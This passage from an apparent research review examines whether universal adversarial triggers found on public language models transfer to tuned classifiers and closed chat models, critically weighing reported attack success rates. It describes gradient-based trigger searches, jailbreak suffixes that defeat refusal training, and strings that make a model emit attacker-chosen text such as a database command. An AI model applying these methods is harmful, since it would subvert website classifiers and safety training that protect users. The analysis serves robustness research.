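One of the phrases is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", the kind of wording that Wallace and colleagues had barred because it changes what the review says. Putting "bad bad bad" in front of the reviews was enough to cut accuracy to 38%. Sampling random words and keeping those that most raised the classifier's loss cut it to 11%, without using gradients. The low accuracies are therefore weak evidence that a fluent trigger can exploit a real flaw. The project used labelled reviews to attack an ordinary sentiment classifier, and did not try the phrases on a prompt-based model. But the filter and the perplexity penalty don't depend on labels, so an attacker could combine them with Xu and colleagues' word-filling objective.

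## Whether the trigger still works after tuning for a task

Xu and colleagues searched for triggers on RoBERTa-large and then tested them on classifiers they had tuned from the same model. Among closed models, this is the easiest case for an attacker. Each classifier starts as an exact copy of the source model, so if a trigger works on the source model but fails on the classifier, the tuning must be the reason.

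### Six tasks and four templates

The classifiers covered six tasks. Three were safety tasks: detecting fake product reviews, fake news and hate speech on Twitter. Two were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the last was to sort news stories into four topics. Each classifier learned from 16 labelled examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news, which are harder to recognise.

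Xu and colleagues used four templates for every task. Two were "null" templates, which put the blank right next to the text and add no words. The other two added words written by hand, such as "It was ____." for film reviews. Each kind had one template with the blank before the text and one with it after.

The table compares five random words with five-token triggers found by a separate search for each side of the blank. It gives the mean ASR over the four templates, with standard deviations in brackets.

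| Task | Examples per class | Random words | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 64 | 17.7% (±13.9) | 36.0% (±21.2) |
| Fake news | 64 | 12.8% (±7.9) | 61.8% (±23.9) |
| Hate speech | 16 | 29.2% (±16.9) | 51.1% (±17.4) |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 16 | 8.1% (±5.4) | 43.7% (±7.4) |
| Film reviews (SST) | 16 | 33.0% (±21.0) | 62.6% (±21.6) |
| News topics | 16 | 5.6% (±4.5) | 43.9% (±38.3) |
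| Mean of the six | | 17.7% | 49.9% |

The triggers beat random words on all six tasks, so at least some of the weakness survives tuning. The size of the effect is much less certain. On news topics, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the mean, so at least one of the averaged results must have been below 11% or above 77%. An operator may unknowingly decide whether the attack works by choosing one template over another. On fake reviews, the gap between triggers and random words is small compared with the spread and wouldn't be convincing by itself.

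The published standard deviations probably make the comparison look noisier than it is. A template that random words easily disrupt is probably easily disrupted by triggers too, so the difference between the two on each template would be more informative than two separate averages. But the standard deviations leave out variation from the trigger search. All the results in the right-hand column come from six triggers, three for each side of the blank. Another run of the search would have produced different triggers, and nobody knows how much the average would have changed.

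Shorter triggers did worse. With three tokens, the position-specific triggers averaged 36.0% and random words 12.4%. Going from three tokens to five added about fourteen points for the triggers and five for random words, so some of the triggers' gain comes from inserting more tokens of any kind. The all-purpose triggers averaged 48.4% at five tokens, so an attacker who can't tell which side of the text the blank is on loses almost nothing by using them.

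### Three tries per text

The published average of 49.9% counts a text as flipped if any one of three triggers flips it, so a single trigger can flip fewer than half of the correct answers. If the three triggers were independent and equally effective, each would flip about 21%, since three triggers at 20% each would score $1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$.

Independence is only an assumption. If the three triggers all flipped the same texts, each would score 49.9% alone. If no two triggers flipped the same text, they would average just under 17%. So the average success rate of a single attempt is between about 17% and 50%, and the published figures don't narrow that range.

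The random words also had three tries, so they are the right comparison. Comparing one random string with the best of three triggers would have credited the search with successes that come from trying repeatedly. If the tries are independent, the random words' 17.7% corresponds to about 6% per string, so triggers still do about three times as well. Their real advantage per try may be larger, because many of the triggers consist of similar website leftovers and probably flip many of the same texts. The second and third tries would then add less for triggers than for random words, which have nothing in common.

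Xu and colleagues compared their triggers with random words, but not with random pieces of website text, which would have been a useful control. If three arbitrary rows of button labels flipped 40% of answers, the gradient search would explain little of the triggers' effect, and an attacker could do without it.

The averages also leave out the direction of the change. A trigger that makes a film-review classifier answer "negative" to everything would have an ASR of 50% on a balanced test set, because it would flip every positive review and no negative one. It would be useless to somebody trying to pass off a bad review as a good one. In the example Xu and colleagues chose to show, a single trigger turns "fake" into "real" for a news story and "hate" into "harmless" for a tweet, which is what an attacker would want. They don't report how often the changes went the other way.

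Xu and Wang later ran a second test on the same model and six tasks, with the same numbers of examples, but only with the blank after the text. On every task, at least one setting of their naturalness weight gave an ASR above 70%, and the best results on news topics and both film-review sets were close to 100%. These figures are the best from a range of weights, so they can't be compared directly with the 49.9% average.

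It is also unclear how many tries Xu and Wang allowed. Their printed formula scores one trigger at a time. If they followed it, single triggers did better in their tests than sets of three did in the original tests, which is a large improvement for mostly the same search. If they kept the three-try rule of the method they compared against, the improvement is less surprising. Either way, a second team found that triggers from the public model still work after prompt-based fine-tuning.

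### Templates and training examples

A hand-written template offers some protection. Xu and colleagues found null templates easier to attack, while the position of the blank had no clear effect. Xu and Wang saw a large difference between null and hand-written templates on four tasks, but little difference on fake news and fake reviews. They suggest that these two tasks are harder and that a simple template does not make the classifier robust enough on them.

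Neither team tested why the extra words help. A phrase like "It was ____." restricts what can sensibly fill the blank, and when the blank comes last, it also puts two words between the blank and the trigger. Either effect could be enough on its own. Since half of the templates in the averages are null templates, the averages probably overstate the danger to a website whose template has even a short phrase around the blank.

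Xu and colleagues report that more training examples per class also lower the ASR, whereas triggers planted in the public model stay effective. This fits the idea that each round of tuning moves the classifier a little further from the source model. But the number of examples doesn't explain the differences between tasks. The fake-news classifiers had four times as many examples per class as the film-review classifiers, yet had the second-highest ASR in the table.

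All of these classifiers were built for situations with very little labelled data. A film website with fifty thousand labelled reviews would probably have a more robust classifier, and it would also have less reason to use prompts. The experiments show the direction of the effect, but they don't measure how safe such a website would be.

### Conventional fine-tuning

Conventional fine-tuning weakened the attack most. With no blank to attack, Xu and colleagues looked instead for strings that move the vector at the special first position as far as possible in the public model:

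$$\max_{t} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \left\lVert F(x) - F(x, t) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $F(x)$ is the vector at the first position for a plain text $x$, and $F(x, t)$ is the same vector after the trigger $t$ is added to the text. They also tried a second objective, which made the public model worse at recognising the special token, but reported results only for the objective above.

The five-token strings from this search had an average ASR of 9.3% on the tuned classifiers, compared with 7.0% for random words. With three tokens, the searched strings did slightly worse than random ones, at 4.0% against 4.8%. The conventional classifiers had this stability while being about as accurate on clean text as the prompt-based ones (82.9% against 83.8% on average).

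Random words flipped 17.7% of the answers of prompt-based classifiers. Conventional classifiers are thus steadier against any inserted words, even ones nobody optimised, and this part of the difference does not come from weaknesses inherited from the public model. Perhaps prompt-based classifiers are more easily disturbed because the trigger sits close to the blank they fill in, while conventional classifiers use the first position, which summarises the whole text.

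Xu and colleagues base their own explanation on two-dimensional plots of the models' vectors. In prompt-based classifiers, adding a trigger usually moved the vector at the blank a long way, though not as far as a planted trigger did. In conventional classifiers, adding a trigger hardly moved the vector at the first position, but tuning moved it drastically. They conclude that tuning shifts the vector and so spoils a trigger prepared beforehand.

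The plots also fit a simpler explanation, that the search never found a weakness for tuning to remove because the string hardly moves the vector even in the untuned model. In that case, premise 1 would fail rather than premise 2. Comparing how far the best string and random words move the vector in the untuned model would help distinguish the two explanations. Xu and colleagues say only that they have so far been unable to construct better triggers for this setting, so another search might succeed.

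Prompt-based tuning can make a classifier more robust to attacks that replace parts of the input text. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) reports that it improved performance under attack by an average of 8% compared with adding a new classification layer, over five datasets, four attacks and three models. The paper attributes the weaker results of the added layer to its random starting weights and to the mismatch between filling blanks in pre-training and classifying afterwards. However, Xu and Wang cite a comparison by Nookala and colleagues in which prompt-based models did worse than fully fine-tuned ones on a collection of adversarial texts.

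The first of these results doesn't contradict the trigger experiments. Substitution attacks usually work by querying the finished classifier many times, and a classifier that stays close to its pre-training may well resist them better. But an attacker can also exploit that closeness by preparing a trigger on the public model. A website might therefore prefer prompts if it is worried about patient attackers with access to its classifier, or conventional fine-tuning if it keeps the classifier hidden.

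### Image classifiers tuned from a public model

Research on images suggests that conventional fine-tuning may not be a reliable defence. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would mislead any classifier tuned from a public image model. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. As with text triggers, the attacker knew neither the task nor its data.

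Ban and Dong first measured how much each layer changes during fine-tuning. The higher layers, closest to the output, changed most. The lower layers, which detect edges and textures, changed least, presumably because edges look similar in every kind of picture. Ban and Dong therefore ignored the model's output and searched for a pattern that increases the activity of the first layer. In a refined version, they also optimised the pattern on random noise of varying brightness so that it would depend less on the pictures used in pre-training.

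On ResNet-101, one of the models attacked, an older universal pattern aimed at the model's final answers caused 88% errors on the original task, but only 44% on average across ten tasks after fine-tuning. The simplest version of the first-layer attack caused fewer errors than the older pattern on the original task (37%) but more after fine-tuning (67%). The refined version averaged between 72% and 95% errors on the three models in the main results.

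Xu and colleagues chose their triggers by their effect on the source model's output, the method that did badly here. The triggers may therefore have failed against conventional classifiers more because of this choice than because such classifiers are safe. The lesson may not carry over to text, where an attacker can't spread a faint change over the whole input.

The percentages can't be compared with the 49.9% either. Ban and Dong use "attack success rate" for the plain error rate, which includes pictures that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. They also tested each pattern at four stages of the search and reported the best result. Success varied greatly by task, as it did for text. With ResNet-101 and the refined pattern, the error rate was 95% for recognising pet breeds and 11% for reading house numbers.

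They also found that more tuning made one classifier more vulnerable to attack. After five passes through its training data, it classified 95.4% of clean pictures and 55.0% of attacked ones correctly. When training finished after nineteen passes, its accuracy had risen by 1.6 points on clean pictures but dropped to 29.0% on attacked ones. This differs from the text result, where extra examples helped, but further passes through the same pictures don't add new examples.

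### Frozen weights

If tuning protects a classifier, one whose public weights never change should be the most exposed. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) explains that operators often freeze the public weights and train only small added modules, because fully fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computing and storage. A soft prompt is one such module.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Xu and Wang tried their RoBERTa triggers on a RoBERTa classifier with a soft prompt. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) comes closer. It tests a proposed defence for prefix-tuning, a relative of the soft prompt that also leaves the public model's weights unchanged, on three text datasets against five attacks, including the universal trigger of Wallace and colleagues. That trigger search normally uses the gradients of the classifier under attack, so such a test shows what an attacker with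 full access can do, but not whether a trigger prepared on the untuned model would work. No published experiment seems to have settled this for soft prompts.

The unchanged weights help the attacker. But a soft prompt trained on labelled reviews makes the correct label word more probable, so the trigger has to shift the probabilities further than in the public model to change the prediction.

The nearest evidence again comes from images. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked models built on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that traces the outlines of objects. Other teams had adapted SAM to find shadows, camouflaged animals, and organs in medical scans. These teams had tuned its image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors, with small added modules, and had fully retrained the part that draws the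 outlines.

Using only the public SAM, Xia and colleagues lowered the medical model's overlap score from 81.9 to 5.2, where 100 means the predicted and true outlines match exactly. The best earlier attack in their comparison lowered it to 25.7. So an attack prepared on a public encoder can ruin the predictions of a model that uses a lightly tuned version of that encoder, even when the rest of the model is new.

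This evidence about universal triggers is weaker than it might seem, because the attack adapts its universal starting pattern to each picture in ten further steps on the public model. Xia and colleagues tested their two improvements separately on medical scans, where a basic attack brought the score to 40.8. Adding the universal starting pattern lowered it only to 37.5, while adding noise during the search, to imitate the unknown effects of tuning, lowered it to 6.3. Almost all of the damage therefore came from work on the individual picture. The wider evidence on such attacks is also thin. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) calls the transfer of earlier attacks on SAM's encoder to downstream models "barely verified".

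### From a wrong label to a chosen text

Each of the six text tasks has two or four labels, and the attack counts as a success whenever the model's answer is wrong. With two labels, a wrong answer must be the other label, but with four news topics, a trigger could turn "sports" into "business" when the attacker wanted "politics" and still count as a success. Image research has the same limitation. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes the earlier attacks it builds on as untargeted, and counts its own attack as a success only if the model gives the label the attacker chose.

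Controlling free text is harder still, and Xu and Wang list translation and dialogue among the uses they did not test. A classifier makes one decision, so the trigger only needs to push one label word below another, whereas producing a chosen sentence requires the model to get every token right. If a trigger gave each token of a fifty-token answer a 90% chance of being right, the whole answer would be right about once in two hundred attempts. An even chance of success would require nearly 99% per token. A high ASR on film reviews is therefore almost no evidence that the same kind of string could make a model write what the attacker wants.

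In *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs* (Liang, Li and Yu, 2024), the attacker instead puts the text that the model should produce into the input, between two fixed strings. Together, the strings act as an instruction to ignore everything else and repeat the text between them, so they can stay the same whatever that text is.

To find the strings, Liang and colleagues minimised the loss

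$$L(t_1, t_2) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid a, t_1, Y, t_2, b, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}\big)$$

where $Y$ is the wanted text with its $n$ tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two strings, and $a$ and $b$ are whatever stands before and after the insertion. They averaged this over 5,000 examples made from public collections of instructions. For each example they cut the user's text at a random point, inserted the attack there and set a wrong or unrelated answer as the target. They ranked replacement tokens by the same gradient estimate as the searches for classifier triggers. They also gave extra weight to the least likely token in the answer, since one bad token is enough to spoil the copy.

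The search was run separately on two public chat models, Qwen-2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. On 800 test examples, Qwen-2 reproduced the chosen text exactly 67.8% of the time and Llama-3.1 54.1%. A plain English sentence telling the model to ignore other instructions and output the following text succeeded about 12% of the time on both. That sentence is at a disadvantage because it doesn't mark where the wanted text ends, but it reached only 14% and 15% when outputs that began correctly and then ran on also counted. Inserting the attack near the end of the user's text instead of the beginning raised the success rate by about ten points.

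This is a stronger kind of control than flipping a label. An attacker could place the strings in a document and make the model output, say, a database command that another program then runs. The control is also narrower, because the attacker has to write the whole answer into the input, where a person or a filter may see it. Chat models readily repeat a passage when asked. The experiment shows that a trigger can make them do it at the wrong moment, which is a smaller step than making them compose a harmful answer.

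The results test premise 2 only for an operator who does no tuning. If the film website runs the public Llama-3.1 with its own written instructions, the attacker has the exact model and lacks only the instructions. Liang and colleagues measured success on instructions that the search had not used, but these came from the same collections as the ones it had used.

Liang and colleagues also tried the strings on eight related models of other sizes and versions. The strings produced exact matches 13% to 49% of the time, compared with 6% to 13% for the plain sentence. On the smallest Llama model, the strings did only slightly better than the sentence, at 13.3% against 11.0%. When the output had to be in a machine-readable format, they did worse than the sentence on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, at 19% against 25%. Liang and colleagues suspect that related models share training data,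 or that some newer models start from the weights of older ones, but they tested neither idea. None of the eight was a copy of the source model tuned for a particular task, and that case has yet to be tested for text generation.

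## Whether the trigger works on a different model

An attacker who can't find out which public model the film website started from may search for triggers on the wrong one. If premise 3 holds, this shouldn't matter much, because a closed model built on another base would share the weakness. Liang and colleagues' strings kept part of their effect on eight other models, but all eight were related to the source models. Other teams have tried triggers on models with a different design or a different owner.

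### From RoBERTa to BERT

Xu and colleagues tested the triggers they had found on RoBERTa-large against classifiers they had tuned from BERT-large. They used the same six tasks and four templates, and again counted an attack as a success if any of three triggers worked. The table gives the mean ASR of the position-specific triggers on both models.

| Task | 3 tokens, RoBERTa | 3 tokens, BERT | 5 tokens, RoBERTa | 5 tokens, BERT |
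|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 34.7% | 28.1% | 36.0% | 38.3% |
| Fake news | 45.5% | 46.3% | 61.8% | 47.7% |
| Hate speech | 45.3% | 48.0% | 51.1% | 47.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 27.4% | 21.8% | 43.7% | 18.6% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.4% | 57.3% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| News topics | 29.9% | 30.5% | 43.9% | 45.9% |
| Mean of the six | 36.0% | 38.7% | 49.9% | 41.3% |

The five-token triggers kept just over four fifths of their effect, so guessing the wrong model did little to weaken the attack. But Xu and Wang, who later repeated the test, note that BERT resembles RoBERTa in architecture, pre-training data and training method.

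The result also depends heavily on the template. On the IMDB reviews, the mean ASR is 18.6%, with a standard deviation of 28.2 over the four templates. This is only possible if one template has an ASR of about 60% or higher and the other three average 5% or less. The attack would turn most of a website's correct answers into wrong ones if the website used the vulnerable template, but few if it used any of the others.

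The BERT test did not compare the triggers with random words, so it is unclear how much of the 41.3% is due to the search. On RoBERTa, random strings of the same length flipped 17.7% of predictions. If random words flip as many on BERT, the transferred triggers did more than twice as well, but if they flip, say, 35%, almost none of the triggers' advantage over random words transferred.

At least one BERT classifier may have been less steady than its RoBERTa counterpart, changing its answer easily whatever text was inserted. The three-token triggers did slightly better on BERT than on RoBERTa, although the search had picked them for their effect on RoBERTa. The whole increase comes from the SST reviews, where the ASR rose from 33.4% on RoBERTa to 57.3% on BERT. On the other five tasks, the average fell from 36.6% to 34.9%. The jump on SST could also be chance.

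The results on BERT suggest that a trigger's wording matters. The position-specific triggers beat the all-purpose ones by nine points at three tokens (38.7% against 29.8%) and by eight at five (41.3% against 33.3%). If BERT reacted the same way to any odd string, two sets of equal length should have done about equally well. This is weak evidence, since each set has only three triggers per layout and one unusually effective trigger could produce the gap.

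Lengthening the position-specific triggers from three tokens to five added fourteen points on RoBERTa, where the search ran, but fewer than three on BERT. Most of the gain was therefore specific to RoBERTa.

### A second test on BERT

Xu and Wang tried triggers of three, five and seven tokens on BERT-large. Some came from the original search and some from their own search for more natural wording, which used five weights on naturalness at each length. The following figures average their results over the six tasks, and the last column shows the lowest and highest average among the five weights.

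| Trigger length | Original search | Search with a naturalness term |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 60.8% | 38.4% to 43.9% |
| 5 tokens | 44.9% | 47.6% to 50.0% |
| 7 tokens | 49.1% | 51.8% to 58.4% |

Xu and Wang conclude that their triggers transfer better than the original ones, especially the longer triggers. At five and seven tokens, every weight had a higher average than the original search, so they didn't get this result by picking the best weight afterwards. But the margin at five tokens is only three to five points, and the original search at three tokens has the highest average in the table. Those few three-token strings probably happened to suit these BERT classifiers, since it would be odd for three tokens to transfer so much better than five or seven from the same search.

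The three-token figure also shows how much such results can vary between laboratories. Xu and Wang's examples of the original method are the same strings that Xu and colleagues had published for templates with the blank at the end. These strings apparently averaged 60.8% in one test, while the set they belonged to averaged 38.7% in the other. Half of that set's average is based on templates with the blank at the start, which used different triggers. If those triggers averaged just under 17%, the two results would agree. Otherwise the difference must come from the tuned classifiers or the scoring. With sixteen labelled examples per class, another draw of examples may produce a noticeably different classifier.

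The natural triggers lost much of their effect on BERT. On RoBERTa, the best weight brought the ASR close to 100% for news topics and both sets of film reviews. On BERT, the best five-token results for these tasks were 54.6%, 53.3% and 60.1%. The attacker's success therefore depended heavily on having the right source model.

A trigger that works half the time may not even help an attacker get a bad review past the classifier. Many of the BERT results on two-label tasks lie between 40% and 60%, about what a trigger would score if it made the classifier give the same answer for every text. Neither team reports the direction of the changes on BERT, and this second test didn't include random words for comparison either.

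### Llama 2 with a random baseline

Xu and Wang included the control when they moved their RoBERTa triggers to Llama 2, a public model from Meta. They used the version with 7 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as RoBERTa-large. Llama 2 generates text from left to right and has no built-in blank to fill, so they put the word "mask" in brackets where the blank would be and prompted the model to replace it with one of the label words. They tuned the model for each task using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

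The triggers did clearly better than random words, so the effect didn't come from inserting just any words. This comparison makes the result better evidence for premise 3 than the larger-looking numbers for BERT, as do the facts that the downstream model was tuned and its base had a different design. Xu and Wang also picked the triggers at random from those they had found, rather than reporting only the best. A hand-written template had protected some of the RoBERTa classifiers but made much less difference here.

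The scoring makes the attack somewhat easier on Llama 2 than on RoBERTa, though. Xu and Wang counted Llama 2's answer as correct if the right label appeared among its first five tokens. A trigger that makes the model write something irrelevant would therefore count as a success, although a website might discard an answer that isn't a label. The same rule applied to random words, so the comparison between them and the triggers still holds, but the share of reviews that received the opposite label may be smaller than the ASR.

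### GPT-3.5 without tuning

Xu and Wang also tried the five-token triggers on GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model from OpenAI. They could not tune it, so they gave it the instruction and the text with the trigger inserted, then scored the answers as they had for Llama 2. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 23.8% to 64.2%, depending on the task. They call this a preliminary check and conclude that the triggers also work on the closed model.

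The highest ASR was on fake news, where GPT-3.5's accuracy without a trigger was only 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels. When a model is mostly guessing, many of its correct answers are lucky, and any change to the text may make them wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model knows the answer to some texts and guesses evenly among $k$ labels on the rest, and that it guesses afresh whenever somebody alters the text. Let $a$ be its accuracy without a trigger. All its wrong answers are guesses, so its lucky answers make up a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all texts. A fresh guess on one of these is wrong with probability $(k-1)/k$. Even a trigger that does nothing but prompt a new guess would then have

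$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1-a}{k\,a}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to the accuracies that Xu and Wang measured.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy without trigger | Reported ASR | ASR from guessing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 2 | 92.5% | 23.8% | 4.1% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 86.8% | 51.0% | 7.6% |
| Hate speech | 2 | 68.6% | 39.9% | 22.9% |
| News topics | 4 | 68.1% | 62.1% | 11.7% |
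| Fake reviews | 2 | 58.0% | 39.9% | 36.2% |
| Fake news | 2 | 54.9% | 64.2% | 41.1% |

On fake reviews, fresh guesses could account for nearly the whole effect. The film reviews are much better evidence, because GPT-3.5 was good at judging them and still lost a quarter of its correct answers on one dataset and half on the other. The formula is only a rough guide, since a real model may lean towards one label instead of guessing evenly. It also doesn't account for how random words would affect texts the model understands. On SST, random words flipped 33.0% of RoBERTa's correct answers, more than the triggers flipped on GPT-3.5, although the random words were given three tries. Running the same test on GPT-3.5 with random words would have settled the matter with little extra work.

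Since nobody had tuned GPT-3.5 for the tasks, this test leaves out premise 2. It resembles the case where a film website sends each review to a hosted model with a written instruction. It doesn't show whether the trigger would work on a closed model that the operator had first trained on labelled reviews.

### A suffix for closed chat models

The best-known claim of transfer to closed models concerns a different kind of failure. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looked for a string that makes them comply when it stands at the end of the request. They searched for it by minimising

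$$L(t) = -\log p\big(y_1^{*}, \ldots, y_H^{*} \mid x, t\big)$$

where $x$ is the request, $t$ is the suffix, and $y_1^{*}$ to $y_H^{*}$ are the tokens of an opening line that agrees to the request. They specified only the opening because a model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to answer. The opening also restates the request. If the target were only an agreeable first word, the search could find a suffix that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead.

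The search by Zou and colleagues is close to *AutoPrompt*, but it compares replacements at all positions of the string before making the single best swap. With this small change, their search made Vicuna, a public chat model, produce the exact target text in 88% of 100 cases, compared with 25% for *AutoPrompt*.

The search for a universal suffix starts with one request and adds another each time the current suffix works on all those already included. It also sums the loss over several public chat models, which favours strings that work on all of them. An attacker who doesn't know the target's base model has good reason to do the same, because a string that works on three models is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one.

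Without access to the models' weights, Zou and colleagues report success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They suggest that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. If so, the source and target models were somewhat related, even though they came from different developers.

This is indirect evidence for the film website. The suffix overcomes a model's training to refuse requests, and a review classifier doesn't refuse requests. The search also used example requests, so the attacker knew what kind of task the suffix was for. But the experiment showed that a string optimised on small public models could change the behaviour of commercial systems that the attacker could reach only through public interfaces.

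### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the same search on thirteen open models. They optimised three triggers for each of 21 sources, which were single models or groups of models, and reported the average result for each source. Each of the 63 triggers took up to 24 hours of computing.

Meade and colleagues also changed how successes were counted, using Llama-Guard, a model trained to judge whether a response is harmful. Zou and colleagues had counted a response as harmful unless it contained one of a list of refusal phrases, so a nonsense answer would count as a success. One response that Meade and colleagues print gives advice on preventing the crime that the request was about, and a check for refusal phrases could easily count that as a success too.

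They then subtracted the success rate without the trigger:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max\big(0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without trigger}}\big)$$

Subtracting the baseline compliance rate matters because some of the models were already unsafe. Koala, one of the thirteen, complied with 32% of the test requests without a trigger, while both sizes of Llama 2 complied with none. A 40% success rate with a trigger would be a gain of eight percentage points on Koala but forty on Llama 2.

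Meade and colleagues began with the three groups of source models that Zou and colleagues recommended, all made up of Vicuna and a similar model called Guanaco. Some of these triggers worked on a chat model called MPT, and triggers found on Vicuna alone also worked on Guanaco. On Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and one version of Starling, the mean gain was zero. Because the formula never gives a negative value, a mean of zero shows that none of the triggers raised the number of harmful responses.

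Developers had trained all three of these models on preferences, meaning judgements about which of two responses is better. The models the triggers transferred to had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers. The division isn't perfect, because the triggers also sometimes failed on OpenChat, which had no preference training for safety.

The searches on preference-trained models did no better at producing triggers that worked on other models. Triggers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and triggers from the larger model failed on the smaller one. This is weaker evidence against premise 3 than the models' shared developer and design would suggest, because it is partly a failure of premise 1. A trigger that doesn't work on its source model can't show whether a working one would transfer. The three triggers found on the larger Llama 2 had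 an average gain of four points on that model itself, equal to one of the 25 test requests, and two of them gained nothing.

The failure of the Vicuna triggers is more informative because they worked on Vicuna itself. When Meade and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the phrase-matching measure, triggers found on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna succeeded on an average of 88.5% of the requests used in the search. The same kind of trigger produced no gain on Llama 2, which Zou and colleagues had listed among the models their suffixes could work against.

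Meade and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones, several of which they reproduced. On four open models that both teams tested, their triggers did about as well as the original triggers. They object to generalising from those results. They use "reliably" to mean that most runs of the search should yield a good trigger, and "consistently" to mean that a trigger should work on most other models. In their tests, the search met neither standard. They leave open whether some trigger could mislead a preference-trained model.

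Part of the disagreement comes from reporting the best trigger's success rate instead of the average. In the repeated experiment on the smaller Llama 2, the best of three triggers succeeded on 84.6% of the requests used in the search, close to the 88% that Zou and colleagues had reported, but the average was 50.0%. On new requests, the best trigger succeeded 59.7% of the time and the average was 38.0%. An attacker can test all three on the source model and keep the best, but that trigger may not be the one that transfers, and testing them on a closed model requires querying it.

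*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its abstract claims that a suffix from this search is inherently universal and transferable, even if the attacker used only one model and one request. This claim and the results of Meade and colleagues could both be true if the search only occasionally finds a string that transfers well. That would still worry the operator of a closed model, since many attackers can each try a few strings. For a single attacker who gets one attempt, how well the strings transfer on average matters more.

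A universal trigger can work on almost any request to one model and fail on nearly every request to another. Meade and colleagues tested triggers on four models that had learned to refuse from example answers, using 25 requests that the search for the triggers hadn't used. The gains were higher than on the requests the search had used, and the triggers also worked on requests about quite different subjects.

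These findings are less discouraging for an attacker of the film website than the zero gains suggest, because a small review classifier has usually had no preference training, like the models to which triggers did transfer. Meade and colleagues made three of those models by tuning the public Llama 2 base on example answers. Triggers from other models transferred well to one of the three, and also to Koala. However, in this comparison Meade and colleagues picked the best source for each target, which an attacker without contact with the target could not do.

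### GPT-3.5 again, and GPT-4

Meade and colleagues also tried their triggers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 with the phrase-matching measure, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They report these results in an appendix and advise against drawing firm conclusions from them, because OpenAI may have patched the models against such triggers without announcing it, and because outsiders don't know what filters or hidden instructions a closed model uses.

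OpenAI could plausibly have patched GPT-4 before the second test, because Zou and colleagues had sent their preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. If it did, the low success rate would be weak evidence about whether GPT-4 originally shared Vicuna's weakness, though it would still be the relevant number for somebody attacking GPT-4 at that time.

A success on a closed model is easier to interpret than a failure. When a trigger works on GPT-3.5, it must have got past whatever stands in front of the model, so premises 3 and 4 both held for that attack. When it fails on GPT-4, either premise could be false, and an outsider can't tell which. That is why Meade and colleagues base their argument on open models, where they controlled everything around the model and could attribute failures to the trigger not working on the model itself.

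These closed models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM-2 and the Claude of 2023) have long had successors, so the success rates describe how transfer worked in 2023 and 2024. None of the teams had tuned the closed models for a task. The tests therefore show that some strings found on public models could affect a commercial system as its developer served it, but they don't cover the full chain from a public source model to a tuned classifier on an unrelated closed base.

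### Searching on the closed model itself

A more recent attack looks similar but needs no transfer between models. Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe, answers a developer's question about a text by returning a probability for each allowed answer. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) looked for a short suffix that would turn Jev's correct "yes" into "no". Without using a public model or gradients, they sent candidate suffixes to Jev, kept the sixteen that most raised the probability of "no", and made new candidates by changing a few words at a time. Jev replies in about 0.3 seconds, and a search with 2,000 queries took about two minutes.

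To make the suffix universal, Liu and colleagues scored each candidate by its average effect on ten documents. The resulting suffixes flipped the model's answer on 43% of unseen documents, and on between 3% and 67% in individual datasets. A neutral note flipped none. They also banned words that name the subject of the question, so that the suffix wouldn't change the right answer. One suffix found on scientific papers then flipped 90% to 100% of answers in five other tasks, such as deciding whether a news story is about sport.

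Liu and colleagues call this last result transfer, but they reused the suffix on another task with the same model. The result shows universality across tasks and does not support premise 3. Strictly, it is a query attack followed by reuse.

The distinction may not make an operator much safer. If the film website and thousands of other customers use the same hosted model, an attacker can open an account, search for a trigger on a task of their own and then post it as a review. They don't need to query the website or find a public model that shares the hosted model's weaknesses. Premise 3 matters most for attackers who can't rent the target's base model or can't get probabilities from it.

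Some other attacks on Jev involve different models. Liu and colleagues mention a study by Wang and colleagues, who searched for a suffix on a local stand-in without querying Jev. That is a transfer attack, but the suffix states a new request from the user, so it changes what the text says. Liu and colleagues also mention work by Lan and colleagues and the JevAdvBench benchmark. Both test transfer between models, but they edit each text separately, so they don't test one fixed string on many inputs.

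### One image pattern for several closed models

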